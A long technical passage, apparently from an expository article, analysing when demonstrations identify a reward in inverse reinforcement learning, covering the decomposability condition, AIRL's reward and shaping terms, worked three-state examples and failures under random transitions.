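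Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability in training. Adding 50 to the reward for reaching A and subtracting 50 from the reward for reaching B leaves the action's average reward unchanged. If the probabilities become 60% and 40%, the same change adds 10 to the average, or subtracts 10 if the signs are reversed.

Training in a deterministic environment does not constrain the rewards for transitions that never occur there. In the three-state example, the expert never goes from S to B by action a, or from S to A by action b, but after the swap these are the only transitions out of S. A learner with an unrestricted reward r'(s,a,s') may therefore have assigned them any values.

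Skalse and Abate extend this to a general impossibility result. If a model of the expert predicts the same behaviour for rewards related by S'-redistribution, then demonstrations cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under any other dynamics, even if the change affects only one state. The result covers both entropy-regularised and ordinary optimal experts. Using a distance between rewards with a maximum of 1, they also show that the set of rewards that fit the same policy has a diameter of 1 under the new dynamics, however small the change. These worst-case results concern every reward that fits the data, so they do not imply that a particular algorithm will choose a bad one. But an algorithm that transfers well must rely on something besides the demonstrations, such as a restriction on the reward.

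Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor, which can make even next-state shaping fail. Suppose a learner recovers r + γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) and an engineer optimises it with a discount factor γ₂. The recovered reward equals r + γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is correctly shaped for γ₂, plus an extra term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). The potential Φ is arbitrary, so the extra term can outweigh the true reward r. Their result exempts only environments with trivial dynamics, where discounting cannot affect the choice of action.

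The theorem on S'-redistribution relies on rewards that can depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the reward can depend only on the state, or on the state and action, S'-redistribution cannot change it. A state-action reward can still include shaping through its dependence on the action, as r' does. A state-only reward cannot depend on the action, but some shaping may still be possible if γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has the same average for every action in a state. Whether non-constant potentials with this property exist depends on which states lead to which others in the training environment.

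## The decomposability condition and the recovery theorem

Kang gives a criterion for ruling out such potentials. Demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only Φ for which, in each state s, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has the same average for every action. Random transitions raise further problems, but the criterion is simple under deterministic dynamics. Each action then leads to a single state, so the averages are equal exactly when Φ has the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step.

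### Linked states

Fu and colleagues call two states "1-step linked" if some state can lead to either of them in one step (Definition B.1). If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z, even if no state leads to both x and z in one step. An environment satisfies the decomposability condition if all its states are linked. A state need not be linked to the states it leads to, because links come from shared predecessors.

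Links matter because of what an expert's choices show. If action a leads from s to x and action b leads from s to y, a state-only reward pays r(s) for both, and the action probabilities satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ[V(x) − V(y)].

Each choice therefore gives the difference in soft value between two successors of the same state. If all states are linked, adding these differences along a chain gives the difference between any two states, which determines V up to a constant. The reward then follows from r(s) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s').

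One can check the condition on a graph by listing the set of successors of each state, merging any two sets that share a state, and repeating until no two sets overlap. The condition holds if one set remains and it contains every state. A state with no predecessor appears in no set, so the condition fails if there is a starting state to which the agent cannot return.

| Environment | Transitions | Sets after merging | Condition |
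|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state cycle | L → R; R → L | {L}, {R} | fails |
| Two states with a stay action | L → L or R; R → L or R | {L, R} | holds |
| Three-state environment with S, A and B | S → A or B; A → S; B → S | {A, B}, {S} | fails |
| The same with a stay action in S | S → S, A or B; A → S; B → S | {S, A, B} | holds |
| Loop with a detour | X → Y or Z; Y → X; Z → Y | {Y, Z}, {X} | fails |

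Gleave and Toyer give two examples that fail the condition: the two-state cycle and a grid on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. If the grid is coloured like a checkerboard, every action takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. All cells of the same colour are linked, but no white cell is linked to a black one. Adding a stay action in a single cell links the two colours, because that cell's successors then include both itself and its neighbours. A grid therefore already satisfies the condition if an agent that walks into the outer wall stays where it is.

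Fu and colleagues say that an ergodic environment, one in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, satisfies the condition if a stay action is added to every state. The stay action links each state to every state it leads to, so any path through the environment is also a chain of links.

### The lemma and the theorem

The name "decomposability" comes from Lemma B.1, which separates a sum into its parts. Let p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂ be functions of the state such that

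p₁(s) + q₁(s') = p₂(s) + q₂(s')

for every possible transition from s to s'. If all states are linked, then p₁ and p₂ differ only by a constant, and so do q₁ and q₂.

To prove it, we rearrange the equation to p₁(s) − p₂(s) = q₂(s') − q₁(s'). The left side depends only on s, so the right side has the same value at all successors of s. Any two 1-step linked states are successors of a common state, so q₂ − q₁ has the same value at both. Chains of these links connect all states, so q₂ − q₁ equals some constant k everywhere. Every state has at least one successor, so the rearranged equation gives p₁ − p₂ = k everywhere too.

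Fu and colleagues state the equation "for all s, s'", which, read literally, includes pairs of states with no transition between them. The lemma would then be true in any environment, but nobody could apply it, because demonstrations provide no information about impossible transitions. Gleave and Toyer restrict the equation to transitions that can occur. The proof in the AIRL paper also has a sign error in the rearrangement, but it doesn't affect the conclusion.

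Theorem 5.1 concerns a true reward r(s) and a learned reward r'(s) that have the same soft-optimal policy in the training environment. Let f = V_r − V_r' be the difference between their soft value functions. Rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term averaged over the next state, and here each action has only one next state, so

r'(s) − r(s) = γf(s') − f(s).

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so f(s') must be the same for all successors of s, provided γ is not zero. If all states are linked, f equals a constant c everywhere, and r'(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c. Since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

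The theorem excludes γ = 0 because an agent that ignores the future gets the same reward for every action when the reward depends only on its current state. It therefore chooses at random, whatever the reward is. The expert's behavior is informative about a state-only reward only because the expert cares which states its actions lead to.

Later methods have taken over the condition. *f-IRL*, for example, assumes it in its own proof that the algorithm recovers a disentangled reward.

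### What goes wrong in the three-state environment

The three-state environment that Fu and colleagues use to illustrate entangled rewards does not satisfy the decomposability condition. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but S is the only successor of A and of B, so S is linked to neither. A state-only reward learned in this environment can therefore differ from the true reward by more than a constant.

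Suppose γ = 0.9 and the true rewards are 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. We then add 2 to the reward in S and subtract 2/0.9, about 2.22, from the rewards in A and B. Every visit to S leads to A or B on the next step, where the deduction is discounted to 2. The changes cancel whichever action the agent takes, so its policy stays the same and the alteration cannot be detected from demonstrations.

In a test environment that adds a "stay" action in S, the gain and the loss are no longer linked, so an agent can collect the 2 at every step without incurring the deduction. Ignoring entropy bonuses, the returns from S are as follows.

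| Plan | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in S for ever | 0 | 20 |
| Go to A on every lap | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Go to B on every lap | −4.74 | −4.74 |

Under the true reward the agent should visit A, but under the altered reward it should never leave S. With the entropy bonus, an agent chooses to stay on 43% of its visits to S under the true reward and on 94% under the altered one. Both rewards depend only on state, and both explain the expert's behavior perfectly in the training environment.

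If the expert already has the stay action during training, all three states are linked and the ambiguity disappears. The expert then takes action a 49% of the time, action b 8% and the stay action 43%. The log-ratio of the frequencies for a and b is 1.8, so V(A) − V(B) = 1.8/0.9 = 2. Similarly, the frequencies for a and for staying give V(A) − V(S) = 0.15. Setting V(S) = 0 gives rewards of −0.85 in S, 0.15 in A and −1.85 in B, each 0.85 below the true reward.

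Even this constant can matter if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the test environment has an exit from S with no reward after it. Under the recovered rewards, visiting A on every lap is worth −3.75 and leaving at once is worth −0.85, so the agent leaves, although visiting A is still worth 4.74 under the true reward. The theorem assumes that the agent collects rewards forever, so for the constant to have no effect, a final state would have to receive it too. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's training loss omits the state an agent enters when the episode ends, so AIRL cannot learn a reward for that state.

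### Why the condition is also necessary

Cao and colleagues restate the condition. It fails exactly when there are two sets of states, S₀ and S₁, with S₁ neither empty nor the whole state space, such that every transition into S₁ comes from S₀ and every transition out of S₀ goes to S₁. The agent is then in S₁ at one step if and only if it was in S₀ at the step before. Its choice of action never affects whether it enters S₁, so how much it values being there can't be inferred from its choices.

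This gives a general way to construct rewards that nobody can tell apart, which is to add c to the reward of every state in S₀ and subtract c/γ from the reward of every state in S₁. A state in both sets gets both changes. In the three-state environment, S₀ contains only S, and S₁ contains A and B. On the checkerboard grid, S₀ contains the white cells and S₁ the black ones. Cao and colleagues find "decomposable" an unfortunate name, since an environment satisfies the condition when no such division exists. They use "reward-decomposable" instead.

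By Corollary 4, demonstrations under deterministic dynamics identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Theorem 5.1 shows that this condition is sufficient. To see that it is necessary, suppose that not all states are linked, and let f be a potential that is constant within each group of linked states but differs between groups. The successors of any state all belong to one group, so γf(s') − f(s) depends only on s, and adding it to the true reward gives another state-only reward with the same policy.

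The added term cannot be a constant k. If it were, f(s) = γf(s') − k would hold for every transition. At the state where f is largest, this gives f(s) ≤ −k/(1 − γ), and at the state where f is smallest, it gives f(s) ≥ −k/(1 − γ). So f would have to be constant, which it is not.

The proof also shows how much information is missing when the condition fails. Each group of linked states has one free number, and a state with no predecessor is its own group. Only one combination of these numbers is the harmless constant, so with two groups, as in the three-state environment, one more number would settle the reward. The true difference in reward between S and A would be enough.

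The econirl documentation explains the failure by saying that different components of a badly connected graph can have different constants. This is true of the potential f, but the change in reward is not always constant within a component, because it depends on the component of a state's successors as well as the state's own. In the loop with a detour from the first table, Y always leads to X, and only Y leads to X, so adding 1 to the reward in X and subtracting γ from the reward in Y leaves the policy unchanged. This changes the reward in Y but not in Z, although Y and Z are linked and therefore in the same component.

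Cao and colleagues use this loop to illustrate a different result, about experts with a deadline. An expert who knows that the episode will end after a fixed number of steps changes its policy as the end approaches, and these changes give extra information about the reward. With a horizon of 7 steps and a known final reward, Cao and colleagues can identify the reward in the loop up to a constant, even if it depends on the action. The agent can get from any state of the loop to any other, and the loop has no fixed period like the checkerboard's because it contains cycles of two and three steps. These two properties are not enough to identify such a reward when the expert has no deadline.

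Even when the condition holds, the true reward may not be state-only, and demonstrations can sometimes show this. If two states both lead to x and y, an expert with a state-only reward must choose x over y with the same odds in both, because the odds depend only on γ[V(x) − V(y)]. Cao and colleagues generalise this in their Theorem 5, which states that a state-only reward that explains the policy exists if and only if some function V satisfies all such equations at once. If none does, they suggest using the V that fits best by least squares, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

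### Text generation

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the dynamics are deterministic. Each text, or "prefix", has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. "The cat sat" and "The cat slept" are linked because both follow "The cat", but neither is linked to "The dog sat". Different prefixes never share a successor, so links cannot extend beyond the one-token continuations of a single prefix. These linked groups are as small as they can be in an environment with choices. The decomposability condition therefore fails, and Theorem 5.1 does not guarantee recovery of the reward.

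Restricting the reward to states achieves nothing here because each state contains the action that led to it. A learner can assign a reward of log π(a|s)/γ to the prefix formed by adding a to s. This reward depends only on state, but it contains nothing except the expert's policy. It also explains that policy, assuming the episode ends once the writer has collected the reward for the finished text. A finished text then has value log π(a|s)/γ, where a is its last token. One step earlier, the exponentials of the discounted values are the probabilities π(a|s), which sum to 1, so the value of the prefix s is its own reward. The same calculation applies at each earlier step, back to the prompt.

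More generally, one can give unfinished prefixes any rewards at all and still fit the same policy by adjusting the rewards of finished texts. Without discounting, demonstrations do determine the total reward of each finished text up to a constant for each prompt, because

log π(text | prompt) = total reward − V(prompt).

They therefore rank two complete answers to the same question, but only by the probability the expert assigns to each, and they cannot show which words account for the reward.

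The ambiguity matters if the test environment lets the writer do something new, such as delete its last token. For example, a reward could add 1 to some prefix and subtract 1/γ from each of its continuations. A writer that can only append tokens gains nothing overall, but one that can also delete could repeatedly add and delete the prefix's last token, collecting the 1 each time it adds the token and never reaching a continuation.

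Shortening the state to a window of recent tokens mostly doesn't help. If the state is the last two tokens, "the cat" has successors such as "cat sat" and "cat slept". These successors are linked to each other, but they all begin with "cat", so no chain of links connects them to a state that begins with "dog". All states are linked only if the state is a single token, because then every state can lead to every other. But a reward that depends only on the latest token is of little use for judging text.

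### Checking the condition in continuous control

The graph check requires a list of all states and their successors, which nobody has for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Fu and colleagues write, without showing it, that the condition holds in all the environments in their experiments, which include a point mass in a maze and a simulated four-legged robot. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks, either Atari games or control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

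The decomposability condition fails in a simple model of a point mass. The state is the mass's position x and velocity v, and the action is a force. In a time step of length δ, the position changes to x + δv, and the force changes the velocity. All successors of a state then have the same position and differ only in velocity, so no chain of links connects two different positions. Some simulators update the velocity first and use the new velocity v' to move the mass. The condition still fails, because the next state satisfies x' − δv' = x whatever the force was, so only states with the same value of x − δv are linked.

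In all these cases, the agent cannot control some feature of the next state. The condition holds exactly when the only such features are constants. In a linear system whose actions have fewer dimensions than its state, there is always at least one combination of the state's coordinates that the action cannot affect for one step, so the condition always fails. Legged robots are not linear, and simulators often repeat an action over several time steps. Chains of links may then spread much further, and this argument does not show whether the condition holds. It does show that the condition fails in a common treatment of Atari games, where the state is the last few frames of video, because linked states share every frame except the newest, as in the two-token window.

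For the point mass, the ambiguity arises because a state-only reward can contain the term γΦ(x + δv) − Φ(x), which depends only on position and velocity. If Φ is higher near a goal, this term rewards moving towards the goal. It does not change the optimal policy in the training environment. But in a test environment with a steady current, an agent could swim towards the goal just fast enough to stay in place and collect the reward for progress at every step.

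This problem disappears if both the true reward and the learned reward depend only on position. Their difference then cannot vary with v, but γΦ(x + δv) − Φ(x) does vary with v unless Φ is constant. The true reward can therefore be identified up to a constant, even though the decomposability condition fails. However, the designer must know in advance that velocity doesn't matter to the expert. That assumption would be wrong for a robot whose task is to run fast.

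Testing the condition on data is also difficult. Two recorded trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same continuous state, so the data contain hardly any pairs of successors with a shared predecessor. Dividing the state space into cells produces such pairs, but some are false. For example, a slowly moving mass may leave its cell or stay in it depending on where in the cell it started, and a graph of cells would treat both outcomes as successors of a single state. A simulator that one can reset to a given state is more useful, because one can then try several actions from that state.

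The demonstrations must also include the transitions that link states. Kang describes this requirement as connectivity and coverage, since a transition that the environment allows but the expert never makes can't be used to compare values. An entropy-regularised expert eventually takes every action, but it may take some too rarely for them to appear in 50 demonstrations.

Long chains make the estimated reward less accurate because each link adds estimation error. If each estimated difference in value has an independent error of 0.1, the error over a chain of 100 links is about 1, as large as the difference in reward between S and A in the three-state example. Cao and colleagues point out that, more generally, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward when the equations for V are badly conditioned. They measure conditioning by the ratio of the largest singular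 value to the second smallest, because the free constant makes the smallest always zero. A robot that moves only slightly in each time step is likely to need long chains, so a realistic number of demonstrations could be too few to recover its reward, even if the reward is identifiable in theory.

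## Splitting the discriminator into a reward term and a shaping term

Linked states make a state-only reward recoverable, but AIRL cannot simply make its score a function of the state. At convergence the score has to equal log π_E(a|s), which differs between actions unless the expert chooses at random. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the score must therefore depend on the action or the next state even when the true reward does not. Fu and colleagues deal with this by building the score from two learned functions of the state:

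f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

An engineer later reuses the reward term g in a new environment. The shaping term γh(s') − h(s) is potential shaping with h as the potential, and it makes the score depend on the next state. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward is state-only, the expert's advantage has the same form, r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s), so g = r and h = V* fit the demonstrations perfectly. The AIRL paper shows in its appendix (Theorem C.1) how far any other solution can differ from this one.

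### The training loop

AIRL starts with demonstrations, an untrained policy π and untrained functions g and h. It then repeats four steps, which are a slightly more detailed version of Fu and colleagues' Algorithm 1.

1. Run π in the training environment and record its transitions (s, a, s').
2. Compute log π(a|s) under the current policy, both for these transitions and for the expert's.
3. Train g and h together by logistic regression to tell the two sets of transitions apart, using f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s) as the log-odds that a transition came from the expert.
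4. Give each of the policy's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s), and improve π on these rewards with any reinforcement learning method.

The demonstrations have to include next states but not the expert's action probabilities, because the only policy in the formula is the learner's. Fu and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They collect 10,000 steps per update for their simulated running and swimming robots.

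At the end of training, the engineer keeps g and discards the policy, the discriminator and h. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the source code for AIRL in the open-source Python library imitation, has a separate property for each reward. One gives the policy its training reward from the full score, and the other, "reward_test", removes the shaping and returns the underlying reward network.

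An engineer could keep h and transfer the whole score as a function of s and s'. Shaping written with the next state doesn't change the optimal policy under new dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same and final states have zero potential. Keeping h could speed up or slow down learning. In the training environment, the full score is close to the expert's advantage, so it shows at each step which action is better, whereas g alone may give reward only at a distant goal. But h contains values from the old environment. If a wall now blocks the old route, h still gives a new agent extra reward for approaching the wall, which may slow its learning.

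### Why the reward term must not depend on the action

Fu and colleagues first write the score with a reward term g(s,a), and they use a reward that depends on state and action for tasks that need only imitation. For recovering a reward, this version has a serious flaw. Kang shows that under deterministic dynamics, one can choose any function h and then set

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(T(s,a)) + h(s),

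where T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to. Substituting this into the score cancels both h terms and leaves f = log π_E(a|s). The discriminator's output is therefore the same for every h, and nothing in the training objective favours one choice over another.

In the three-state environment with a stay action in S, the true rewards are 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B, and γ = 0.9. The expert's soft values are 8.48 in S, 8.63 in A and 6.63 in B. The table gives g for three choices of h that all fit the expert's policy exactly.

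| State and action | h = 0 | h = V* | Smallest g and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, stay | −0.85 | 0 | −0.79 |
| S, a (leads to A) | −0.71 | 0 | −0.24 |
| S, b (leads to B) | −2.51 | 0 | −1.52 |
| A, return to S | 0 | 1 | −0.39 |
| B, return to S | 0 | −1 | −0.97 |

With h = 0, the reward term is the log of the policy, and with h = V* it is the true reward. The last column shows the solution with the smallest sum of squares over all the values of g and h. A slight penalty on large values would select this solution, and the implementation for small environments documented in econirl's *AIRL* includes such a penalty. Here the shaping term accounts for only part of the difference between a and b. The true reward in S is the same for both actions, but g is still 1.28 higher for a than for b, compared with 1.80 higher when h = 0.

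Suppose the test environment swaps the destinations of a and b. The agent should now prefer b by 1.8 in Q-value under the true reward, but it still prefers a by 0.76 under the reward in the last column. Fu and colleagues say that the shaping term in the general form "helps mitigate the effects of unwanted shaping". It does so here, but not enough to make the agent choose b.

econirl's *Identification Boundary* attributes the problem to shaping terms that themselves depend on the action. Ordinary potentials are enough to cause it, as all three columns show. The fault lies in g, which can use the action to look up the old destination and so undo whatever h contributes.

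A state-only g cannot do this because it must have the same value for all three actions in S, so the shaping term has to account for every difference between them. Users of AIRL software may need to impose the restriction themselves. The shaped reward network in the imitation library takes the action as an input by default, and a user who wants a state-only reward has to switch that input off.

If the true reward does depend on the action, a state-only g may be unable to fit the expert at all. In a test of this case, econirl's AIRL failed all eight numerical checks, and its policy differed from the correct one by 0.40 in total variation, a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. The documentation's claim that such a discriminator cannot represent differences between actions is slightly too strong, since h(s') can represent those that look like differences in value between destinations. But if two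 actions lead to the same state and one uses more fuel, both must get the same score.

### Theorem C.1

The theorem assumes that the true reward is state-only, that the dynamics are deterministic and that all states are linked. It also assumes that training has converged, so that f equals the expert's advantage on every possible transition. Then there is a constant c such that, in every state,

h(s) = V*(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

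To prove it, we write the advantage in terms of r and V* and set it equal to the score:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s).

Following Kang, let Δ = h − V* and δ = g − r be the errors in the two learned functions. Subtracting the right side from the left gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every transition from s to s'. By Lemma B.1, Δ is then a constant c everywhere, provided γ is not zero. The equation becomes δ(s) = c − γc, so g exceeds r by (1 − γ)c.

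Fu and colleagues state only that g and h are correct up to constants, not how the two constants are related. Gleave and Toyer track the constants in their version of the proof but make a sign error when they apply the lemma to h. Carrying that sign through would make the error in g equal to (1 + γ)c. Their theorem's conclusion still holds because they, too, claim only that the two errors are constant.

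The part of Theorem C.1 about g also follows from Theorem 5.1. The optimal policy under f is the expert's, and f differs from g by a shaping term, so the optimal policy under g in the training environment is also the expert's. Theorem 5.1 then implies that a state-only reward with this property equals r up to a constant. Theorem C.1 goes beyond Theorem 5.1 by showing that h recovers the expert's value function.

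The proof requires an exact solution, which AIRL may not reach. If f is wrong by up to ε on each transition, Δ can differ by up to 2ε/γ between two successors of the same state, and these differences can add up along a chain of links. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the error in h could vary by as much as 1.1 between states ten links apart. The reward term may therefore be noticeably distorted even if the discriminator's output is close to 1/2 everywhere.

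Economists have another way to separate reward from value, which allows the reward to depend on the action. They assume that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. Kang's example is a model of bus maintenance in which the anchor is replacing the engine. Under deterministic dynamics, the converged score for the anchor action a₀ gives

log π_E(a₀|s) = r(s,a₀) + γV*(T(s,a₀)) − V*(s),

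and with r(s,a₀) known, these equations have exactly one solution for V* when γ is below 1. The rewards of the other actions then follow. In the three-state environment, if staying in S is known to pay 0, the equation is −0.848 = 0.9V*(S) − V*(S), so V*(S) = 8.48, which is correct. This approach does not require linked states, and it even determines the constant. But someone has to supply a correct reward for every state, and in A and B, where the agent has only one action, that means supplying the answer. econirl describes a variant called AIRL-Het that builds anchors into the adversarial training.

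### Recovering the reward in the three-state environment

With a state-only g, the same example has six unknowns, the values of g and h in each of the three states. Setting f = log π_E gives one equation for each transition.

| Transition | Expert's probability | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| S → S | 0.428 | g(S) − 0.1h(S) = −0.848 |
| S → A | 0.491 | g(S) + 0.9h(A) − h(S) = −0.712 |
| S → B | 0.081 | g(S) + 0.9h(B) − h(S) = −2.512 |
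| A → S | 1 | g(A) + 0.9h(S) − h(A) = 0 |
| B → S | 1 | g(B) + 0.9h(S) − h(B) = 0 |

There are five equations and six unknowns, so we can set h(S) = 0. The first equation then gives g(S) = −0.848. Substituting this into the second and third gives h(A) = 0.152 and h(B) = −1.848, and the last two equations give g(A) = 0.152 and g(B) = −1.848. These values of g are the recovered rewards, and they agree with the earlier calculation from the expert's choice frequencies.

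The size of the offset also follows from Theorem C.1. The true value of S is 8.483, so choosing h(S) = 0 makes c equal to −8.483, and the offset, (1 − γ)c, is −0.848. Any other choice of h(S) would give a different offset, but g(A) would still be 1 higher than g(S), and g(B) 1 lower.

Without the stay action, the expert takes action a 86% of the time and action b 14%. The first equation disappears, and the right sides of the next two become −0.153 and −1.953. The four remaining equations have six unknowns, so two unknowns are free. After setting h(S) = 0, g(S) can still take any value, and the equations then determine the rest.

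| Reward term | g(S) set to 0 | g(S) set to −0.55 | g(S) set to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(S) | 0 | −0.55 | −2 |
| g(A) | −0.17 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| g(B) | −2.17 | −1.55 | 0.05 |

A is 2 higher than B in every column, but only the middle column equals the true reward plus a constant. In the first column, S has the highest reward, which would again mislead an agent if a test environment allowed the stay action again.

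A penalty on large values would make the solution unique here too, but the solution would be wrong. The smallest solution has g = −0.75 in S, 0.72 in A and −1.28 in B, so A appears 1.47 better than S instead of 1. Repeated training runs with this penalty could agree closely on a wrong reward, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the demonstrations have identified the reward.

### Implementation choices that affect recovery

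In their small random environments, Fu and colleagues store the learned functions as tables with one entry per input. In continuous control tasks, they use a linear function for g and a two-layer neural network for h. The network can represent a complicated value function, while g is too simple to absorb most of it. Making g linear also limits which true rewards AIRL can recover. A linear g can represent a reward for running forwards if the state includes forward speed, but it cannot represent a reward that peaks at a goal in the middle of a room unless the state includes a feature such as distance to the goal.

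Making g linear does not remove every ambiguity. Consider again the simple point mass with position x and velocity v, whose next position is x + δv whatever force the agent applies. The potential Φ = kx adds

γk(x + δv) − kx = γδk·v − (1 − γ)k·x

to the reward, and this is linear in the state. If the true reward is v, choosing k = −1/(γδ) cancels it completely and leaves a reward of (1 − γ)x/(γδ), which pays the agent for being far forward instead of for moving fast. The two rewards produce the same behaviour in training. In a test environment where the agent can start further ahead or jump forward, they may not.

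Fu and colleagues add policy samples from the previous 20 iterations so that the reward keeps the signal it gave to earlier policies. This does not change the solution that Theorem C.1 describes, because once the last 20 policies all match the expert, their mixture does too, and the best score is still log π_E. Before then, if the discriminator's formula uses the current policy π while the samples come from a mixture with average action probabilities π̄(a|s), the best score contains an extra term, log(π(a|s)/π̄(a|s)), which is large when the policy is changing quickly. The added samples also preserve the earlier signal only partly. In a run much longer than 20 iterations, they no longer include samples from the earliest policies, which most resemble an untrained agent in a test environment.

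The scale of the recovered reward depends on α, the weight of the expert's entropy bonus. The expert chooses actions with probability exp(A/α), so the score converges to A/α and g to r/α plus a constant. If α is 0.1, for example, the recovered reward is ten times the true one. An agent trained on it needs an entropy weight of 1 to act as randomly as the expert. With a weight of 0.1, it would behave like an agent trained on the true reward with a weight of 0.01. Fu and colleagues report an entropy weight of 0.1 for their running and swimming robots and 1.0 for the point mass.

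econirl gives a sense of how accurate the recovery is with finite data when the conditions are favourable. Its test environment has 16 states, 4 actions and a true reward that is linear in four features of the state. The estimator knows the transition probabilities and recomputes the optimal policy in each round, so errors from reinforcement learning play little part. After 150 rounds on 24,000 observations, the learned policy differed from the expert's by 0.006 in total variation, while the normalised error of the reward was 0.10. Small errors in the policy thus went along with much larger ones in the reward. econirl also reports a loss of only 0.004 when the transitions change, but it obtained this figure by running the already learned policy in the changed environment. It did not train a new policy on g, so the result does not show whether the reward transfers.

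## What breaks when transitions are random

Theorem C.1 assumes deterministic dynamics, as do all of Gleave and Toyer's theorems about AIRL. Theorem 5.1 is stated without this assumption, but its proof requires it. Random transitions also cause an independent problem in training. AIRL's score depends on which next state occurs, while the ideal score does not.

### Linked states are not enough

The proof of Theorem 5.1 compares two state-only rewards, r and r', that fit the same policy. If f is the difference between their soft value functions, then for every action a

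r'(s) − r(s) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s).

Fu and colleagues conclude that f must have the same value at every successor of s. This is correct if each action leads to a single state. With random transitions, the equation requires only that the average of f over next states be the same for every action, so f can vary among the successors of s.

Suppose an environment has three states, X, Y and Z, and two actions, each of which leads to every state with probability 1/3. All states are therefore linked, but the agent's choice of action has no effect on where it goes, so under any state-only reward a soft-optimal agent takes each action half the time. An expert whose true reward is 1 in X and 0 elsewhere behaves the same as one whose reward is 1 in Z and 0 elsewhere. According to Theorem 5.1, these two rewards should lead to the same policy under any dynamics.

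The two rewards produce different behavior in a test environment where the first action always leads to X and the second always leads to Z. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained on the true reward goes to X 71% of the time, and one trained on the other reward goes there 29% of the time. Without the entropy bonus, the agent trained on the other reward goes to Z at every step and never earns any true reward.

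This example is extreme because the actions have no effect in training, but the theorem also fails when they do have an effect. Suppose that from every state a "safe" action leads to Z and a "gamble" leads to X or Y with equal probability. The expert's choices reveal how it values Z compared with the average of X and Y, but not how it values X compared with Y. The table gives three rewards that fit the same expert, and the behaviour each produces in a test environment where the agent can choose directly between X and Y.

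| Reward in X, Y and Z | Chooses the gamble in training | Chooses X over Y in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 0 | 71% | 97% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 71% | 50% |
| −1, 3, 0 | 71% | 3% |

### What the actions have to do

Cao and colleagues write that the role of actions in Fu and colleagues' condition is "not precisely stated", and that under some readings the condition is too weak. The definition of linked states does not mention actions at all. Cao and colleagues give the example of an environment with a single action that can lead anywhere. All its states are linked, but nobody can learn anything from an agent that has no choices. Requiring two different actions to reach the two linked states would rule out this case, but the definition would still be too weak, because the example with probabilities of 1/3 satisfies it.

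Their Corollary 3 gives the exact condition. For each action a, let T(a) be the matrix whose rows are the next-state probabilities from each state, and fix one action a₀. The kernel of T(a) − T(a₀) is the set of functions of the state whose average over next states is the same after a as after a₀, from every state. If some state-only reward explains the expert's policy, demonstrations identify it up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions that belong to all these kernels. This is Kang's criterion for ruling out potentials, written with matrices. Cao and colleagues state it for 0 ≤ γ < 1, but like Theorem 5.1 it has to exclude γ = 0.

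The number of missing numbers is the dimension of the kernel minus one, because the constants take up one dimension. When both actions lead to each of the three states with probability 1/3, the difference matrix is zero, so its kernel contains every function on the states. This kernel has three dimensions, so two numbers are missing. With the gamble, the kernel consists of every v with v(X) + v(Y) = 2v(Z), which has two dimensions, so one number is missing.

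Corollary 4 gives a condition that is easier to check. Suppose that, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities equals the number of possible next states. Then demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked, as in the deterministic case.

The proof combines actions so that the randomness cancels. If one action leads to L with probability 0.8 and to R otherwise, and another does the reverse, then 4/3 of the first minus 1/3 of the second puts all the probability on L. No agent can take such a combination of actions, but we can apply the same weights to the equations for f. The average of f over the successors is the same number K for every action, and the weights add up to 1, so f(L) = K. The same argument works for every other successor. The function f is therefore equal at all successors of a state,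 and so at all linked states.

Random transitions therefore don't prevent the reward from being identified if the actions still have enough independent effects. In the three-state environment with a stay action, suppose each of the three actions available in S succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to one of the other two destinations, with probability 0.1 each. S still has three independent actions for three successors, so the reward is still identifiable. In the gamble environment, adding a third action that leads to X with probability 0.6 and to Y with probability 0.4 would also make the reward identifiable.

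However, the estimate may be poor. The log-ratio of the third action's frequency to the gamble's is 0.9 × 0.1 × [V(X) − V(Y)], so an error of 0.05 in the estimated log-ratio becomes an error of 0.56 in the difference between the rewards of X and Y. If the third action led to X with probability 0.51, the error would be 5.6. Continuous noise has a similar effect. An expert whose next position has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 responds only to a smoothed version of the value function. The smoothing shrinks a ripple in value that repeats every 1 unit of distance to 0.7% of its size, so the expert's choices hardly reflect it.

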